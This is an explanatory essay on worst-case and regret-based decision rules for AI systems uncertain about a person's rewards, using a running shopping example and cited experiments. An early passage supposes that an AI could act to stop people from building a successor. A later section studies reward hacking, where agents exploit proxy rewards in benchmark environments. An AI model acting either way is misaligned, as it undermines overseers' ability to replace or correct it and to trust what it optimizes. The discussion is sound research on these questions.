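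One objection to maximin is that a function that is hard to satisfy can absorb most of the AI's effort. Suppose an assistant has ten hours. Each hour on one task adds 4 to Alice's welfare under the first candidate, and each hour on another adds 0.1 under the second. Splitting the time evenly yields 20 under the first and 0.5 under the second. Maximin spends about 15 minutes on the first task and the rest on the second, which yields about 0.98 under each. Compared with the even split, it gives up about 19 points under the first candidate to gain about half a point under the second. Setting every function to zero at shutdown prevents a function from dominating merely because its scores started out low, but a function whose scores are hard to raise can still dominate.

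A mistaken function in the set could also give the AI a reason to stop people from building a successor, if it predicts that they will notice the mistake and leave that function out. The zero point gives some protection because it is based on what would happen after a shutdown, which includes people building the successor. Blocking the successor would lower the scores of the functions the successor was meant to serve, and maximin forbids this as long as those functions are in the set. The protection disappears if the people have come to value something that is missing from the set.

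### Candidates that are exact opposites

The guarantee does not ensure that the AI does any good. If a function v and its negative −v are both in the set, anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The worse of the two scores is then zero at best, and the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down. Such an AI would still do no harm, on average, by any measure in the set, but it would have no benefit over not building one.

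Adding D3 to D1 and D2 has this effect on single purchases, but a lottery can still help a little. If the assistant stocks both foods half the time and only toast the other half, the averages are 0 under D1, 5 under D2 and 0 under D3. The lottery and an empty shelf have the same worst case, so they tie under maximin, even though the lottery is better for Alice if D2 is true and no worse on average if D1 or D3 is.

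Adding D4 removes this possibility too. Because D3 reverses D1 and D4 reverses D2, any acceptable lottery must now average exactly zero under both D1 and D2. The only mixture of the four purchases that does so is buying nothing every time.

If a reward function is consistent with behavior alone, so is its negative, so a maximin learner that relies only on behavior can never take an action that affects the reward under any candidate. It strictly prefers to do nothing, whereas an averaging learner that gives the candidates equal probabilities is indifferent between its options. Everything useful that maximin does for Alice therefore depends on the premise that excluded D3 and D4.

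### Lexical and soft versions

Some variants of the rule use more than the worst case. *Leximin* compares options by their worst values and breaks ties by their second-worst values, and so on. With D1, D2 and D3 in the set, it ranks the lottery above an empty shelf, because the lottery's values from worst to best are 0, 0 and 5, while the empty shelf's are all 0. But leximin uses the second-worst value only to break a tie, so it does not help the assistant that spent nearly ten hours on a tiny gain.

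A *thresholded* version first keeps only the options that score above some minimum under every candidate, then compares their full values. If the assistant tolerates anything down to −5, then toast, both foods and an empty shelf pass under D1 to D3. Toast has the highest total value, so the assistant buys it. With D4 added, toast no longer passes, and the two remaining options tie at a total of zero. The threshold lets the assistant act despite a possible small harm, but someone has to decide how much harm counts as small.

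Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, preferred a gradual trade-off, partly because it may be impossible to name a suitable threshold in advance. They transform each value with a function that counts losses more heavily than gains and then add up the results. Their most successful function is

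f(x) = ln(cx + 1) for gains, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−cx) for losses,

where c is a positive constant. It leaves zero at zero, lets large gains grow slowly and makes large losses grow very fast. When c is small, the function is nearly a straight line around zero and the rule resembles averaging. When c is large, the biggest loss dominates the sum and the rule resembles maximin. With D1, D2 and D3 in the set, the totals for Alice are:

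| c | Cake | Toast | Both | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.85 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | −22,425 | −49.8 | −50.9 | 0 |

An assistant buys toast when c is 0.1 and nothing when c is 1. Multiplying every value by ten has the same effect as multiplying c by ten, so the choice also depends on the units used for the candidates' values.

A soft minimum does not solve the problem of exact opposites. Because f bends downward everywhere, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, and the total for a candidate and its reverse is negative unless both are zero. When D1 to D4 have equal weights, leaving the shelf empty scores best for every value of c. A soft minimum does allow unequal weights. With c at 1 and full weight on D1 and D2, the assistant still stocks both foods if D3 has a weight below about 0.05. Under strict maximin, D3 counts fully once it is in the set, however implausible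 it is. But choosing these weights is much like choosing a prior, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

Smith and colleagues tested their functions in small grid worlds with two objectives, one for completing a task and one for avoiding damage. In one world, an agent carries bottles along a corridor. It can carry two at a time, but then it has a 10 percent chance of dropping one at each tile. A dropped bottle breaks, and the agent loses 50 points. The function above learned this task faster than the previous best method, which used thresholds. However, the designers wrote both objectives themselves, and neither was the reverse of the other. The experiment therefore shows that a soft minimum can balance known goals, but not that it can work with rival explanations of a person's behavior.

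### Maximin over every reward correlated with a proxy

A learner can keep as candidates all the reward functions that resemble one it already has, instead of listing them one by one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) applied maximin to such a set in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They start with a *proxy*, a reward function that someone wrote or trained to approximate the true one, and a *reference policy*, which behaves tolerably but could be improved. An agent that optimizes a proxy hard enough may find behavior that scores well on the proxy but badly on what people wanted, which is called *reward hacking*.

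Their set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r, measured over the situations and actions that the reference policy encounters. A correlation of 1 means that the proxy ranks everything there correctly and gets the relative gaps right, while a correlation near 0 means that it gives almost no information about the true reward. They also fix each function's mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, which can be set to 0 and 1 without changing which policy is best.

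The set is infinite, but the worst case for a given policy has an exact formula. Let P be the policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² (chi-squared) be a measure of how far the policy's behavior departs from the reference policy's. The worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation is

rP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

The first term comes from the part of the true reward that follows the proxy. The rest is unrelated to the proxy and could be anything, so in the worst case it penalizes exactly the changes in behavior that the proxy does not account for. The second term measures those changes. Suppose r is 0.6 and a policy earns a proxy reward of 2. If χ² is 5, the worst case is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is better than the reference policy. If χ² is 8 and the proxy reward is still 2, the worst case is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, which is worse than the reference policy.

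Liu and colleagues proved that if the true reward is in the set, a policy improves on the reference policy by at least the amount the formula gives, as long as it never takes an action in a situation where the reference policy would never take it. The correlation does not restrict the rewards for such actions, because there are no cases in which to compare the proxy with the truth. A reward function in the set can therefore rate them arbitrarily low. If the reference policy for Alice's shopping had only ever bought cake and toast, maximin would treat buying fruit as possibly disastrous.

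### What happened in five test environments

Liu and colleagues compared their method with occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), an earlier method that optimizes the proxy itself with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They used five environments that researchers had built to provoke reward hacking:

- **Traffic.** The proxy rewards the speed of vehicles where the true reward concerns commuting time.
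- **Pandemic.** The proxy omits the political cost of restrictions.
- **Glucose.** The proxy counts a patient's expected costs instead of the health risk from blood sugar.
- **Tomato.** The proxy counts watered tomatoes but adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- **RLHF.** A language model with 70 million parameters supplies the proxy, and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward.

Rewards in the results below are scaled so that the reference policy's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The worst cases leave out actions that the reference policy never takes.

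| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maximin had the better worst case in every environment. Its improvement in true reward was smaller than ORPO's by about 25 percent in Traffic, 27 percent in Tomato and 35 percent in RLHF. In Pandemic, ORPO did worse than the reference policy while maximin did slightly better, and in Glucose maximin was a little ahead of ORPO. The comparison somewhat favors ORPO because its settings were chosen using the true reward, which nobody could do in practice. When Liu and colleagues scored the Traffic and Pandemic policies on 1,000 sampled reward functions instead of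 a single true one, maximin had higher average rewards and less variation than ORPO over a wide range of correlations.

However, every policy in the table has a negative worst case. The reference policy's worst case is 0, and an agent can always follow it, so a true maximin policy could not score below 0. Training evidently fell short of the optimum, and by the method's own criterion the reference policy was better than all of them. The resulting guarantee was of little use. In Traffic, it was only that the agent would do no more than 268 worse than the reference policy, and the agent actually did 12.70 better.

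Part of the difficulty is estimating how far a policy has departed from the reference policy. ORPO trains a network to do this, and training the network more thoroughly improved ORPO's worst case. In Tomato, the improved version reached −1.09, better than maximin's −1.37. Maximin took actions that the reference policy never takes less often, about 1 time in 100,000 compared with 3 in 100,000 for the improved ORPO. Maximin therefore has the better overall worst case only if an untried action could be worth less than about −13,500. The set does not exclude values that low, so the ranking of the two methods depends on how much weight to give to disasters for which there is no evidence.

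The results also depended heavily on r, which nobody can know without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in every environment except RLHF. The maximin agent earned less true reward than the reference policy at seven of the nine values in Traffic, six in Pandemic, six in Glucose and four in Tomato. Liu and colleagues chose the r with the best worst-case score and suggest starting with a moderate value, but in Pandemic and Glucose only values of 0.7 and above improved on the reference policy.

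Narrowing the set recovered much of the lost reward. In Traffic and Pandemic, one version limited the candidates to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. Its true reward was 16.46 in Traffic, close to ORPO's, and 3.65 in Pandemic, the best of any method. Its worst case within the narrower set was positive in both (0.20 and 0.65). Adding features that the agent had not seen in training made both worst cases slightly negative (−0.12 and −0.17). The narrower set makes maximin less conservative, but assumes that someone has listed the right features and knows which direction is good for each.

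This approach avoids the collapse under opposite candidates because r is positive. If a reward function has a correlation of 0.4 with the proxy, its reverse has a correlation of −0.4 and is not in the set. The same condition means that the set covers errors in a proxy that is broadly right, such as poorly chosen weights or a missing feature, but not cases where a person's behavior systematically misrepresents her values. Suppose somebody watches Alice eat cake, writes down D1 as the proxy, and uses a reference policy that makes each of the four purchases equally often. The correlation between D1 and D2 is then about −0.91. A set built around D1 with any positive r leaves out D2, so if Alice really wants toast, the assistant looks for the worst case in a set that does not contain her true reward function.

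## Setting a common zero and scale for the candidates

So far, an empty shelf has been worth 0 under every reading of what Alice values. This convention helped determine what the assistant bought. Setting the zero at a different purchase can change what it buys, even with no new information about Alice.

A reward function has no natural zero or unit, because adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the preferences it represents. If we added 100 to each of D1's values (10 for cake, −4 for toast, 4 for both and 0 for nothing), or doubled them all, they would still attribute the same preferences to Alice.

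This is harmless with a single reward function. When a learner averages over several candidates, the zero still makes no difference, because adding a constant to one candidate changes every option's average by the same amount, but the units do matter. If D1 and D2 are equally likely, stocking both foods has the highest average, 3. Multiplying D2 by ten makes toast the best purchase, with an average of 38, while dividing D2 by ten instead makes cake the best, with an average of 4.7.

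Worst-case rules depend on the zero as well as the unit, because they compare a value under one candidate with a value under another. Maximin ranked toast above cake because −4 under D1 is higher than −6 under D2. That comparison is meaningful only if D1 and D2 have been given a common zero and unit.

### The zero acts as a default

Subtracting each candidate's value for cake from all its values sets the zero at cake. D1 then gives 0 for cake, −14 for toast, −6 for both and −10 for nothing, while D2 gives 0, 14, 8 and 6. The table shows each purchase's lowest value under D1 and D2 for every position of the zero, and what maximin selects.

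| Zero at | Cake | Toast | Both | Nothing | Choice with D1 and D2 | Choice with D1 to D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | −4 | 2 | 0 | Both | Nothing |
| Cake | 0 | −14 | −6 | −10 | Cake | Cake |
| Toast | −14 | 0 | −6 | −8 | Toast | Toast |
| Both | −8 | −8 | 0 | −4 | Both | Both |

The option at zero is in effect a default, since it can lose only to an option that is better under every candidate. Stocking both foods is better than an empty shelf under D1 and D2, so it wins when the zero is at "nothing". Under D1, cake is at least as good as any other purchase, so cake wins when the zero is at cake.

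With all four candidates, no option can pass that test, because D3 and D4 reverse D1 and D2. Maximin therefore selects whichever option is set to zero. It led to doing nothing earlier only because "nothing" was the baseline. If cake is set to zero instead, the same rule and candidates lead to filling Alice's shelf with cake.

It is not always clear what counts as inaction, even though inaction may seem the obvious baseline. If Alice already has a weekly cake delivery, she will keep getting cake if the assistant does nothing, and the assistant would have to cancel the order to leave her without any.

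### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an influential attempt to make robots cautious about their goals, ran into this problem. Its example is an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalizes crossing grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

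They proposed treating the engineer's reward function as evidence of what she wants. It is a proxy that she chose because it worked in the environment she had in mind. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time spent on grass, and w is the list of true weights. Their model makes the probability of her writing a given proxy proportional to

exp(β · w·φ̃),

where φ̃ lists the average feature totals when a robot pursues that proxy in the training environment. The number β measures how good she is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then turns this into a posterior distribution over w. The training environment has no lava, so a large penalty for lava would have led to the same behavior there as a large bonus. The posterior therefore leaves the weight on lava wide open.

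This method still needs an assumption about the planner. The person's behavior here is writing a reward function, and the assumption is that she does it well apart from random slips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention handling systematic errors by the designer as future work.

Calculating the posterior exactly would require solving a planning problem for every proxy the engineer might have written. *Inverse Reward Design* tests two approximations. The first uses a sample of possible proxies. In the second, the robot works out how it would behave under the proxy in training, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behavior.

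The robot then draws a set of weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, in one of two ways:

- **Per trajectory.** It adds up the reward of a whole route under each set of weights and judges the route by the lowest total.
- **Per step.** It takes the lowest reward at each step separately and adds those up, so different steps can use different weights.

Taking the worst case at each step is more pessimistic than taking it over the whole plan. Suppose Alice's assistant plans to stock cake one week and toast the next, with the zero at an empty shelf. The plan is worth 6 under D1 and 2 under D2, so its worst total is 2. Taken week by week, the worst values are −6 for cake and −4 for toast. They add up to −10, which is lower than the plan's total under either candidate, because the two worst values come from different candidates.

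Even so, the per-step version was substantially more robust in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected this was because they had only a sample of the posterior. A per-trajectory plan is cautious about every terrain only if a single set of weights in the sample is pessimistic about all of them, whereas the per-step version needs only one pessimistic set for each terrain.

### What happened in Lavaland

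Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass and target squares. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps had 5 percent lava. They measured how often the robot touched lava in four versions of the task:

- **Side effects.** The robot has a feature for lava, but the designer never needed it in training.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agree about every training square but disagree about lava, which looks like a target to one of them and like grass to the other.
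- **Raw observations.** The robot has no feature for lava and sees each square as 50 numbers. The designer fits a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target.
- **Classifier features.** The designer trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and rewards the labels.

In both of the simpler versions, the cautious robot touched lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally. The result was much the same with raw observations, even though nobody had told the robot that lava existed. Every method did much worse with classifier features, because the classifier could label a lava square as a target before the robot evaluated it.

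The robot avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, not because it has worked out that lava is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid "potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold." They expected that robots would need to ask their designers further questions to tell good unfamiliar things from dangerous ones.

### Three reference points for the robot

In the paper's appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that the robot's choices depended on how someone had encoded the features. If the robot has to choose between two actions and we subtract the second action's features from both, the second action is worth zero under every set of weights. The robot then takes the second action unless the first is better under all of them. If we subtract the first action's features instead, the first becomes the default. Shifting the features in training leaves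 the posterior unchanged, so the robot acts differently in the two cases even though its beliefs are the same.

They concluded that rewards need a reference point, and compared three:

- **The initial state.** The robot's starting position is worth zero under every set of weights, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **The training behavior.** The average feature totals from training are worth zero, so an uncertain robot tries to do what it would have done there.
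- **All the other trajectories.** For each w, the robot subtracts log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ, which combines the rewards of every possible trajectory ξ. A route then scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under that w.

With only D1 and D2 in Alice's set, maximin stocks both foods if the zero is the initial state, an empty shelf. If the zero is the training behavior, and that behavior is her usual cake, maximin buys cake. The logarithm puts the zero very close to each candidate's own best purchase. Stocking both foods then has a worst value of about −6, compared with −10 for an empty shelf and −14 for cake or toast alone, so maximin stocks both.

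The training behavior worked best as the reference point in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route like the ones it already knew. They expected the right reference point to vary with the situation, and the posterior does not determine which one to use.

### When the zero is what the person already does

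If a person's own behavior is the baseline and the learner does not know which features are good and which are bad, a cautious assistant will end up imitating her. This happens even though it seems modest to ask only that the assistant do no worse than she does.

Let μ(π) be the list of average feature totals under policy π, and let μ_E be the same list for the person who demonstrates the task. The learner's gain over the demonstrator is w·(μ(π) − μ_E). Suppose the weights can be positive or negative, as long as their sizes add up to at most 1. If the learner's total for some feature differs from the demonstrator's by d, the set contains a reward function that puts all its weight on that feature, with the sign that makes the difference a loss. Under that function the gain is −|d|. The worst-case gain is therefore

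−max |μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ| over all features i.

This is never positive, and it is zero only if the learner matches the demonstrator on every feature. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) derive the same formula in an appendix to *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. A maximin learner with this baseline copies the demonstrator's totals, including any that result from her mistakes.

Even a narrow candidate set can keep an assistant close to a person's habits. If Alice eats cake nine times in ten and toast otherwise, her habit is worth 8.6 under D1 and −4.6 under D2. With that habit as the baseline, the best plan is to stock only cake four weeks in five and both foods in the fifth, which gains 0.2 under each candidate. Nine tenths of the food is still cake. If D2 is true, this plan is worth −4.4 to Alice, but stocking both foods every week would be worth 2. Adding D3 and D4 to the candidate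 set removes even the gain of 0.2.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) showed that a learner who knows the signs of the reward weights can sometimes be sure of doing better than the expert. It treated learning as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward function that makes that policy look worst compared with the expert's. The weights had to sum to 1 and each had to be zero or more, so more of any feature is never bad. The worst-case gain is then the smallest of the differences μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ, which is positive if the learner obtains more of every feature than the expert does.

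They compared their algorithm with an earlier one that matches the expert's feature totals. In a driving simulator, the features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast without caring about collisions and hit other cars 1.1 times per second. The matching algorithm did the same, while their algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The matching algorithm copied this expert's 2.23 collisions per second, while their algorithm drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

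The improvement came from specifying in advance whether each feature was good or bad. Syed and Schapire point out that adding a negated copy of each feature makes the best worst-case gain zero, so their algorithm mimics the expert too. They recommend adding these copies when the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad. The second driving expert resembles Alice under D3, who skillfully pursues what is bad for her. The algorithm could disregard that expert's example only because the designers had already decided that collisions are bad.

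A learner can also know the signs of some features' weights but not others. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) explain that when a learner and a demonstrator encounter a feature equally often, uncertainty about its weight cancels out of the comparison between them. A cautious learner therefore imitates the demonstrator on features whose value is unclear and can improve on the demonstrator on features it is confident about. This works well if the confidence is justified. If the learner became confident about cake by assuming that Alice chooses well, it would buy more cake than she does and mistake that for an improvement.

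### One body of evidence, two zeros

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of how much the baseline matters. An expert takes the top of two routes, which is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. The expert falls at most 20 short of the best route under either reward function, so a learner that allows a shortfall of up to 25 keeps both as candidates.

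| | Top route | Bottom route |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the two reward functions | 100 and 70 | 90 and 90 |
| Worst value | 70 | 90 |
| Gain over the expert | 0 and 0 | −10 and 20 |
| Worst gain | 0 | −10 |

Maximin chooses the bottom route if it uses the values as given, and the top route if it measures gains over the expert. Huang and colleagues prefer the bottom route because its worst value is 90, compared with 70 for the top route. But 90 under one function is better than 70 under the other only if the two functions share a zero and a unit. Adding 30 to every value of the second function would not change the preferences it represents, but it would raise the top route's worst value to 100, above the bottom route's 90.

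Their experiments used the values as given, with weights between −1 and 1 on known features. An expert crossed a 10-by-10 grid that contained four of five terrain types. The learner kept every reward function under which the expert came within 0.5 of the best possible total, then planned for the worst of them on a 50-by-50 grid with all five terrains. Over 100 runs, the learner never entered the unfamiliar terrain and otherwise favored mostly the same terrains as the expert. A comparison agent that gave the new terrain a random weight sometimes crossed it. When 10 percent of moves went in a random direction, the learner occasionally entered the new terrain, though much less often than the comparison agent.

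They also used a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The track had a blue zone and a yellow zone, and the agent did not know what either was worth. One expert had practiced with only the blue zone, which took away 2 points per step, and kept to the right of it. An agent that learned from this expert stayed in a narrow strip between the zones, avoiding yellow as well because it had no evidence about it. Another expert had practiced with only the yellow zone, which added 2 points per step. When the agent learned from both experts, it moved farther right and passed through yellow. More evidence can reduce the caution, at least when the learner may assume that its experts chose well.

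Brown and colleagues compared two baselines on the same evidence. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), starts with a posterior over reward functions and maximizes

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (average value over the worst cases).

The worst cases are a chosen fraction of the posterior, such as the 5 percent in which the policy does worst. With λ at 1, the method optimizes the average over the whole posterior, and with λ at 0, it optimizes only the average over the worst cases. Because the second term averages over these cases, one absurd but very unlikely reward function cannot determine the choice of policy, although it can under strict maximin.

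In one test, a factory's machines had four stages of wear. Replacing parts had a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing was usually cheap but occasionally ruinous. BROIL considered the worst 1 percent of 2,000 sampled reward functions. With λ at 1, it never replaced parts. With λ at 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate settings slightly lowered the average value but made the bad cases much better.

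Another test involved a grid of white and red squares and a single demonstration that stayed on white. BROIL again drew 2,000 reward functions from its posterior, and considered the worst 5 percent. With λ at 0 and values as given, it took a shortcut through a red square. With λ still at 0 but values measured as gains over the demonstrator, it avoided red altogether. White squares might be costly too, so a long white route looks risky when the agent pays the whole cost. When the agent is compared with a demonstrator who also walked on white, much of that cost cancels and red becomes the main risk. (Brown and colleagues call this comparison "baseline regret", although it is with the demonstrator and not with the best available option.)

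When weights could be positive or negative, a strict maximin method aimed to match the demonstrator's feature totals exactly, as the formula for imitation predicts. To do so, it moved partly at random and did not always reach the exit quickly. Both versions of BROIL had better results across the posterior.

Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to robots with continuous movements. In one task, a simulated robot had to collect trash without entering a gray border, and it learned from only three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. With BROIL, the robot collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the border, while the best of five other methods averaged 3.4 pieces and 2.7 steps. In the Atari game Boxing, BROIL beat its opponent by 23.9 hits on average, compared with 1.7 for the next best method. Both comparisons use the best-performing value of λ, which the researchers could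 identify because they knew the true objectives.

### Putting the candidates on one scale

Even after the candidates share a zero, maximin needs a unit for each. With the zero at an empty shelf, stocking both foods is better than nothing under both D1 and D2, whatever the units. Stocking only cake or only toast is not. But if several options are better than nothing under both candidates, maximin's choice between them can depend on the units. Suppose the shop also sells raisin bread, worth 1 under D1 and 6 under D2. Maximin picks stocking both foods, because its worst value is 2 and raisin bread's is 1. If D2's values are divided by ten, maximin picks raisin bread, because its worst value is now 0.6 and that of stocking both foods is 0.2.

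Brown and colleagues fix the unit by rescaling each list of weights to length 1, but the result depends on how the features are measured. Suppose one candidate puts weight only on cake and another only on toast. If cake is measured in slices, the first candidate gives each slice a weight of 1. If it is measured in whole cakes of eight slices, each cake gets a weight of 1 and each slice an eighth. The toast candidate is unchanged, so switching from slices to cakes makes the cake candidate count for less.

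Philosophers face a similar problem with *moral uncertainty*, the question of how to act when one is unsure which ethical theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, brought this work into reinforcement learning. They start from a principle of *proportional say*, by which a theory's influence should depend on how credible it is and not on the size of its numbers. Two ways of equalizing influence use only the values themselves:

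- **By range.** Divide each candidate's values by the difference between its best and worst options.
- **By variance.** Divide each candidate's values by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average.

D1 and D2 both have a range of 14, and their standard deviations are 5.2 and 5, so neither method changes much for Alice. The methods differ more when candidates have differently shaped preferences. Suppose one candidate gives 1 to a single favorite among ten options and 0 to the rest, while another gives 1 to five of them and 0 to the rest. Both have a range of 1, so dividing by the range leaves the gap between a good and a bad option at 1 for each. Their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap 3.3 for the first candidate and 2 for the second, which gives the first more influence.

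Normalizing can also move the zero. If each candidate's values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, zero becomes that candidate's worst option, and the candidates no longer share a baseline. Maximin then leads to stocking both foods for Alice even with D3 and D4 in the set, because "both" is not any candidate's worst option. Yet under D3 and D4, stocking both is still worse than an empty shelf, and normalizing adds no evidence against either candidate.

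Both methods are sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated this for variance with a trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit several people, and an agent can divert it so that it hits one person instead. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. They then added a "doomsday" button that both theories reject:

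| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory, ten people on the track | −1 | −10 | −300 |
| Deontological theory | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Without the button, normalizing over this single choice gives the theories equal influence, so the agent diverts the trolley if it gives the utilitarian theory more than 50 percent credence. With the button, it needs more than about 77 percent, whichever method it uses. The button stretches the utilitarian scale far more than the deontological one, which makes the difference between one victim and ten small by comparison. In the experiments, adding the button changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing in many cases, although it never pressed the button.

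In this example, the agent could ignore any option that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend this to more complicated cases. An agent that makes many decisions also needs a rule for which options to count. Their method averages the variance over the situations the agent encounters, but those depend on its policy, which in turn depends on the scale. The process stabilized in their experiments, but they constructed a case in which it cannot.

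They also tried giving each theory a fixed budget of votes. The doomsday button did not affect this version, but in the simple trolley problem its choice did not depend on how many people were on the track. When they added a compromise that was neither theory's favorite, the method almost never chose it. An assistant that used this method for Alice's shopping would probably pass over "both", which is neither D1's nor D2's first choice.

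Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a common scale might be hard but not impossible to find, and that researchers could ask human experts for it. Rival readings of one person may seem easier to compare than rival ethical theories, since only Alice's own welfare is at stake. An assistant could try to measure each candidate in money, for example by seeing how much she would pay for cake, but her payment is more behavior, which reflects her values under D1 and temptation under D2.

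## Limiting regret instead of loss

Maximin's choice depends on where each candidate's zero is set. A learner can avoid this by calculating an option's *regret* under each candidate, which is how far the option falls short of the best one available. Regret is the difference between two values under the same candidate, so the position of the zero cancels out. Choosing by regret also lets the assistant buy food for Alice when all four readings of her are in the set, although the reason is less reassuring than it sounds.

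### Comparing each option with the best one available

*Minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest regret over all the candidates is smallest. With J(π, R) for a policy's average return and J*(R) for the best possible one, as before, the learner chooses the policy that minimizes

max [J*(R) − J(π, R)] over all R in C.

The rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applied it to planning with uncertain rewards. The set of candidate reward functions can come from limits the user states, answers to questions, or the user's behavior. If the true reward function is in the set and the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy would have been better for the user by more than δ on average.

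Adding a constant to all of a candidate's values doesn't change its regrets, because its best option rises by the same amount as every other option. If we add 100 to all of D1's values, cake is worth 110 and a shelf of both foods is worth 104, so the regret of stocking both is still 6. In the choice between two routes that Huang and colleagues described, adding 30 to one reward function changed what maximin chose. The largest regrets stay at 20 for the top route and 10 for the bottom one, so minimax regret chooses the bottom route with or without the added 30. Minimax regret is, in effect, maximin after each candidate's values are shifted so that its best option is worth zero.

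For Alice, the regrets are:

| Purchase | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Toast | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

With only D1 and D2 in the set, the assistant stocks both foods under minimax regret, as it did under maximin. With all four, it still stocks both, whereas under maximin it left the shelf empty. An empty shelf looks safe only if a missed benefit counts for less than a harm. Under minimax regret the two count equally, so leaving Alice without cake that is worth 10 to her is as bad as making her life worse by 10.

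The rule can still lead to harm. If D3 is true, stocking both foods is worth −4 to Alice. The assistant can say only that no other purchase would have been more than 8 better.

### Why the units and the menu still matter

Minimax regret compares shortfalls under different candidates, so the candidates' values must be in a common unit. If we triple D2's values, the regret of stocking both foods under D2 rises from 6 to 18, while toast's largest regret stays at 14, under D1. With D1 and D2 in the set, the best single purchase under minimax regret then switches from both foods to toast. Maximin would still choose both, so removing the dependence on each candidate's zero point can make the choice more sensitive to the unit.

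An objection to maximin was that the learner can put most of its effort into a candidate that is hard to satisfy. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about worst-case value, which can be low either because a policy performs poorly or because the situation is hard for every policy. Regret distinguishes the two because it measures only how much better another policy would have done.

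Minimax regret overcorrects, though. In the earlier example of an assistant with ten hours to divide between two tasks, maximin gave nearly all the time to the task with the tiny payoff. Minimax regret gives all but about 15 minutes to the other task, which leaves a regret of about 0.98 under each candidate. This allocation heavily favors the candidate with the larger numbers, and those numbers depend on a unit that somebody chose. Dividing each candidate's values by their range would give all the candidates the same maximum possible regret, but ranges are sensitive to options that nobody would choose.

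Even without any rescaling, such options can change the outcome. Suppose the shop starts selling a wedding cake that is worth 20 to Alice under D1 and −30 under D2. With D1 and D2 in the set, the largest regrets become:

| Purchase | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 14 | 14 |
| Toast | 14 | 24 |
| Both | 6 | 16 |
| Nothing | 10 | 20 |
| Wedding cake | – | 38 |

The assistant does not buy the wedding cake, but it now fills the shelf with ordinary cake instead of stocking both foods. Under maximin with a fixed zero, a new product cannot cause this switch, because an option's worst value does not depend on what else is for sale. A defender of regret can reply that the new product has increased what Alice stands to miss if D1 is true. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to guard against missing out. But it is odd for the assistant's choice between cake and both foods to depend on how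 complete its list of products is.

### The regret that no policy can avoid

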